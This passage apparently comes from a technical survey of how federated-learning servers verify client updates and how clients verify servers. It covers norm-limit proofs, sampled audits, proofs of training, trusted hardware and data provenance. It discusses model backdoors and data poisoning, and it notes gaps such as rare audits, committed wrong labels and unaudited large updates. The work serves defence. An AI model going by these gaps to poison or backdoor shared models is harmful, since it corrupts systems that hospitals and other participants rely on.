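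*EIFFeL* (2021) can enforce any test that a server could apply to a single update. The clients share the work of checking one another's updates. With 100 clients, a round of MNIST training took 2.4 seconds, but the data each client sends grows with the square of the number of clients.

*ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) sharply reduced the communication. For 1,000 clients and about 262,000 entries, the paper calculates that each client sends 0.7 MB with no protection, 1.0 MB with ACORN's basic version and over 51 MB with RoFL. Extrapolating from smaller cases gives 240 GB for EIFFeL. The basic version detects cheating but then has to abandon the round. A more robust version removes the cheating clients and continues, with each client sending 1.35 MB if up to 5% of clients cheat and 14 MB if up to a third do.

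A client needs up to 80 seconds on a laptop to prove a limit for an update with 250,000 entries. The time is proportional to the number of entries, so the 1.7-million-parameter digit model would take up to about nine minutes per round. A hospital could manage that, but it would be demanding for a phone.

Waiting for replies also takes time. The more robust ACORN protocol needs more than ten exchanges of messages for 1,000 clients. *Armadillo* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2025) needs three, provided that malicious clients and dropouts together make up less than a third of the total. Other designs divide the trust among several parties. In *PINE* (Rothblum, Omri and colleagues, 2024), a client splits its vector into secret shares, and the norm check adds only a few per cent to the communication, whereas earlier methods increased it 16 to 32 times. *TAPAS* (2026) uses two servers, and *NOMAI* (2026)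 has committees check the limit.

Checking only some of an update's entries saves work, but researchers disagree about whether it is safe. Lycklama and colleagues let the server choose a random sample after the client has committed to its update. A sample of 500 misses every entry over the limit less than 1% of the time if 1% of entries are over, but if only one of 262,000 entries is over, the sample finds it about 0.2% of the time. Lycklama and colleagues think an attack that changes so few entries would have to be extremely sophisticated. Bell and colleagues, criticising another system that samples entries, argue that one or a few large changes can corrupt a model.

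### What a norm limit leaves open

A single malicious client could insert a backdoor into Lycklama and colleagues' models in one round when there was no norm limit, but the attack failed when a limit was applied.

A client that took part in every round could still do harm within the limit. When it tried to make the model read ordinary 7s as 1s, it succeeded less than 10% of the time throughout training. With the rarer European-style 7s, its success rate reached 50% after 75 rounds, because few honest clients had examples that would correct the mistake. Lycklama and colleagues conclude that such a client needs only bad data and can otherwise follow the protocol. They consider this a minor threat for phones, which the server rarely selects, but a hospital may take part in every round.

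### Proving that the training took place

For stronger evidence, a client can commit to its dataset before training starts and later prove that the prescribed program turned that dataset into its update. *ZKBoost* (2026) develops such proofs for models built from decision trees. Its guarantee is that anyone who produces a valid proof must know a dataset from which the training program produces the model. The commitment also fixes the number of rows, so C couldn't report 200 examples in one round and 1,800 in the next, although C could still commit to a dataset containing nine copies of each of its 200 examples.

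Training is much harder to prove than a norm limit because it consists of many steps that each depend on the last. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports that, in one system, a calculation on a batch of 128 MNIST images took 1.5 seconds to run and 16.7 seconds to prove. Another system, using a graphics processor, proved each batch in less than a second for a network with 10 million parameters. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that takes about 15 minutes to prove each training step on VGG-11, an image network. At that rate, a client that took 300 local steps, as in McMahan and colleagues' digit experiment, would need about 75 hours to prove one round.

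Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove every training step for a large language model, so they prove the finished model's loss instead. The trainer commits to the model, an auditor chooses test texts, and the trainer proves the model's loss on them. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds to prove. A federated server could use this method to test the loss of a model it can't see. But the proof doesn't show how the client obtained the model, or how the model behaves on other texts.

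Another approach is to repeat part of the training. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that a trainer keep a record of intermediate models, from which a verifier can recompute selected steps. The record is meant to show that the trainer used the computing power needed to produce the model. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), researchers later found that a dishonest trainer can produce false records with little computing power, and that a full remedy requires a better understanding of optimisation than anyone has now. The original method also requires the verifier to see the training data, which would defeat the purpose of federated learning.

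### Auditing a few steps in secret

*OPFL*, released in September 2026, lets a committee repeat training steps without seeing the data. It is designed for FedSGD, where each client takes one step per round:

1. Before training, each client pays a deposit and publishes a hash that commits it to its whole list of training inputs.
2. In each round, the client computes its gradient and publishes a hash of it. It then splits the gradient into shares, so that no committee member can read it alone.
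3. The committee checks that the shares match the hash. Only then does the protocol choose at random which steps to audit.
4. For an audited step, the client also shares the committed input. The committee repeats the step using secure multi-party computation, which lets its members calculate jointly on data that none of them can see.
5. If the two gradients differ by more than a set tolerance, the committee excludes the update and the client loses its deposit.

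The tolerance is necessary because the secure computation rounds numbers differently from a graphics processor. Before training, the verifier runs 100 honest steps both ways and records the largest difference and 21 percentiles of the absolute and relative differences. To set the limits, it multiplies the highest value of each over the 100 steps by a safety factor, which was 3 for a small image model and 4 for the language model Qwen3. Too few trial steps can make the limits too strict. With 20 steps, the audit rejected 32.4% of honest gradients when another language model, BERT, processed longer texts than in the trial, but with 100 steps it rejected none.

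In tests that assumed the committee audited every step, the audits caught all clients that reused old gradients, reversed or enlarged their gradients, or swapped labels. The clients that swapped labels computed gradients with labels that differed from those in the audit. A client that commits to the wrong labels before training and then trains on them correctly will pass, and *OPFL* acknowledges that it doesn't prevent this kind of data poisoning.

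The cost estimates cover 5,000 gradients from five clients, for an image model with about 62,000 parameters:

| Method | Time for verification and averaging |
|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proofs | 12,190 seconds |
| Secure computation of every step | 1,920 seconds |
| *OPFL*, auditing 10% of steps | 192 seconds |
| *OPFL*, auditing 1% of steps | 19 seconds |

The first figure is an extrapolation from *ZKSL* (Zheng, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which used different hardware. The times also leave out communication and commitments, although the committee has to check every gradient against its hash, whether or not it audits the step. The real saving is therefore probably smaller than the table shows.

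Rare audits deter repeated cheating better than they stop a single attack. With 1% of steps audited, a client that skips 100 rounds has a 63% chance of losing its deposit, while one that cheats once has a 1% chance. *OPFL* calculates that a deposit of about 1.8 times the saved computing cost is enough to make skipping unprofitable, but a saboteur may gain far more than that. The committee also accepts unaudited gradients of any size. One very large update can be enough to insert a backdoor, so a norm limit would still be useful.

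The server must also trust the committee members to follow the protocol and not to pool enough of their shares to read the clients' data.

### Relying on trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement identifying it, using a key that the manufacturer controls. A client could use this process, called attestation, to show the server that it ran the prescribed training program. Attestation can cover many local steps with much less computation than proving each calculation would take. *ExclaveFL* (2024) uses trusted hardware to support claims about how participants trained.

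*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* points out that zero-knowledge proofs depend on hard mathematical problems, whereas attestation depends on the security of the hardware. It also matters who holds the hardware. In Google's newer Gboard system, the hardware protects users' data from the company that operates it. Hardware used to prove a client's honesty would be held by the client, who may have unlimited time to tamper with it.

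### Where the data came from and whether they are true

In *End-to-End Verifiable Decentralized Federated Learning* (2024), a registered device that collects data signs a commitment to each batch. The client then proves that the signature is valid and that it trained on that batch, without revealing the data. If a hospital's scanner worked this way, the hospital couldn't produce a valid proof for training on invented images without the scanner's key.

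The signature covers only what the scanner recorded. If a doctor adds the diagnosis later, somebody can still change it unless the doctor signs it too. The doctor can also sign a diagnosis that is wrong, and the scanner would sign an image of a test object.

A declaration from the client is weaker evidence. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) has the trainer list its data sources and licences in a file and record the file's hash before training. The trainer can't change the list afterwards without detection, but the list could have been false from the start. To save work, clients in a federation would prove only a small share of their training steps, and the server would check a random selection of those proofs.

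No calculation on the stored data can establish that a patient had the disease named in a label. The server would need evidence from outside that data, such as a second doctor's reading of the scan or a later biopsy. Abed and colleagues similarly note that FedPoP, a system that proves local training took place, can't distinguish training on legitimate data from training on corrupted data.

### When the coordinator assigns the data

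In some open projects, strangers contribute computing power to train a language model on public text. The coordinator chooses the text and has its own copy, so it can test whether a contributor used that text.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe a system called Gauntlet that does this. In each round, every contributor receives its own portion of the text, $D^{\text{assigned}}$. A validator applies the contributor's update $\Delta$ to the current model $\theta$, scaled by a small factor $\beta$, and measures how much the loss falls on some text $D$:

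$$\text{score}(\Delta, D) = L(\theta, D) - L(\theta - \beta\Delta, D)$$

The validator measures how much an update lowers the loss on the contributor's assigned text and on a random sample. Suppose the loss falls by 0.04 on the assigned text and by 0.02 on the random text. The contributor probably trained on the assigned text, so the validator records +1. It records −1 if the loss falls more on the random text. Someone who copies another contributor's update should get about as many +1s as −1s, which keeps their running average near 0. The final score multiplies this average by a rating of how useful the contributor's updates are.

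The validator doesn't try to reproduce the update exactly, because contributors are allowed to improve on the standard recipe, such as by processing extra text. A good score therefore can't rule out that a contributor trained on harmful text in addition to the assigned portion. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that some malicious behaviour may escape the test, and that a bad update can be accepted before the contributor's score falls.

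They used Gauntlet to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters in a run that anyone could join. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) then used it to train a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text. That model performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, an older model that Meta trained in data centres. In each round, the validator tested only some contributors on small samples of text, so checking took much less computation than repeating the training.

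Assigning the data also removes much of the variation among honest contributors' updates that makes detectors less reliable in other federations. The 1.2-billion-parameter run gave every contributor's update the same norm, because random portions of the same text should produce updates of similar size. A server can't assign data to hospitals, because it neither chooses their patients nor has a copy of their records.

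*Agora* (2026), another open training project, relies on screening contributors before they join. It can require enough memory and a fast enough connection, which shows that a machine can do the work but not that its owner will do it honestly.

### Proving what the server did

Clients may in turn distrust the server, which could discard a rival's updates or announce a false average. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos et al., 2026) lets the server prove that it followed an agreed rule. Clients publish commitments to their updates and send the unmasked updates to the server. The server sums the updates, excludes any whose cosine similarity with the total is below a threshold, and averages the rest. It then publishes a zero-knowledge proof that it did each step correctly.

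They chose this rule partly because it takes little computation to prove. Krum and the median require sorting, which takes a lot of computation inside a proof. Across the attacks they tested, the average loss of accuracy was below 4%. At the scale of their experiments, the server could produce the proofs and others could check them within minutes. The rule assumes that at most half the clients are malicious.

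In the toy round, the updates add up to (4, 11). Their cosine similarities with this total are about 0.96 for A, 0.84 for B and 0.55 for C. With a threshold of 0.7, the server has to exclude C, and its proof confirms that it applied the threshold correctly. The proof is equally valid whether C is an attacker or a hospital with unusual patients. It also hides which clients the server excluded, to keep attackers from learning how close they can get to the threshold. As a result, an honest hospital wouldn't learn from the proof that the server had left out its data.
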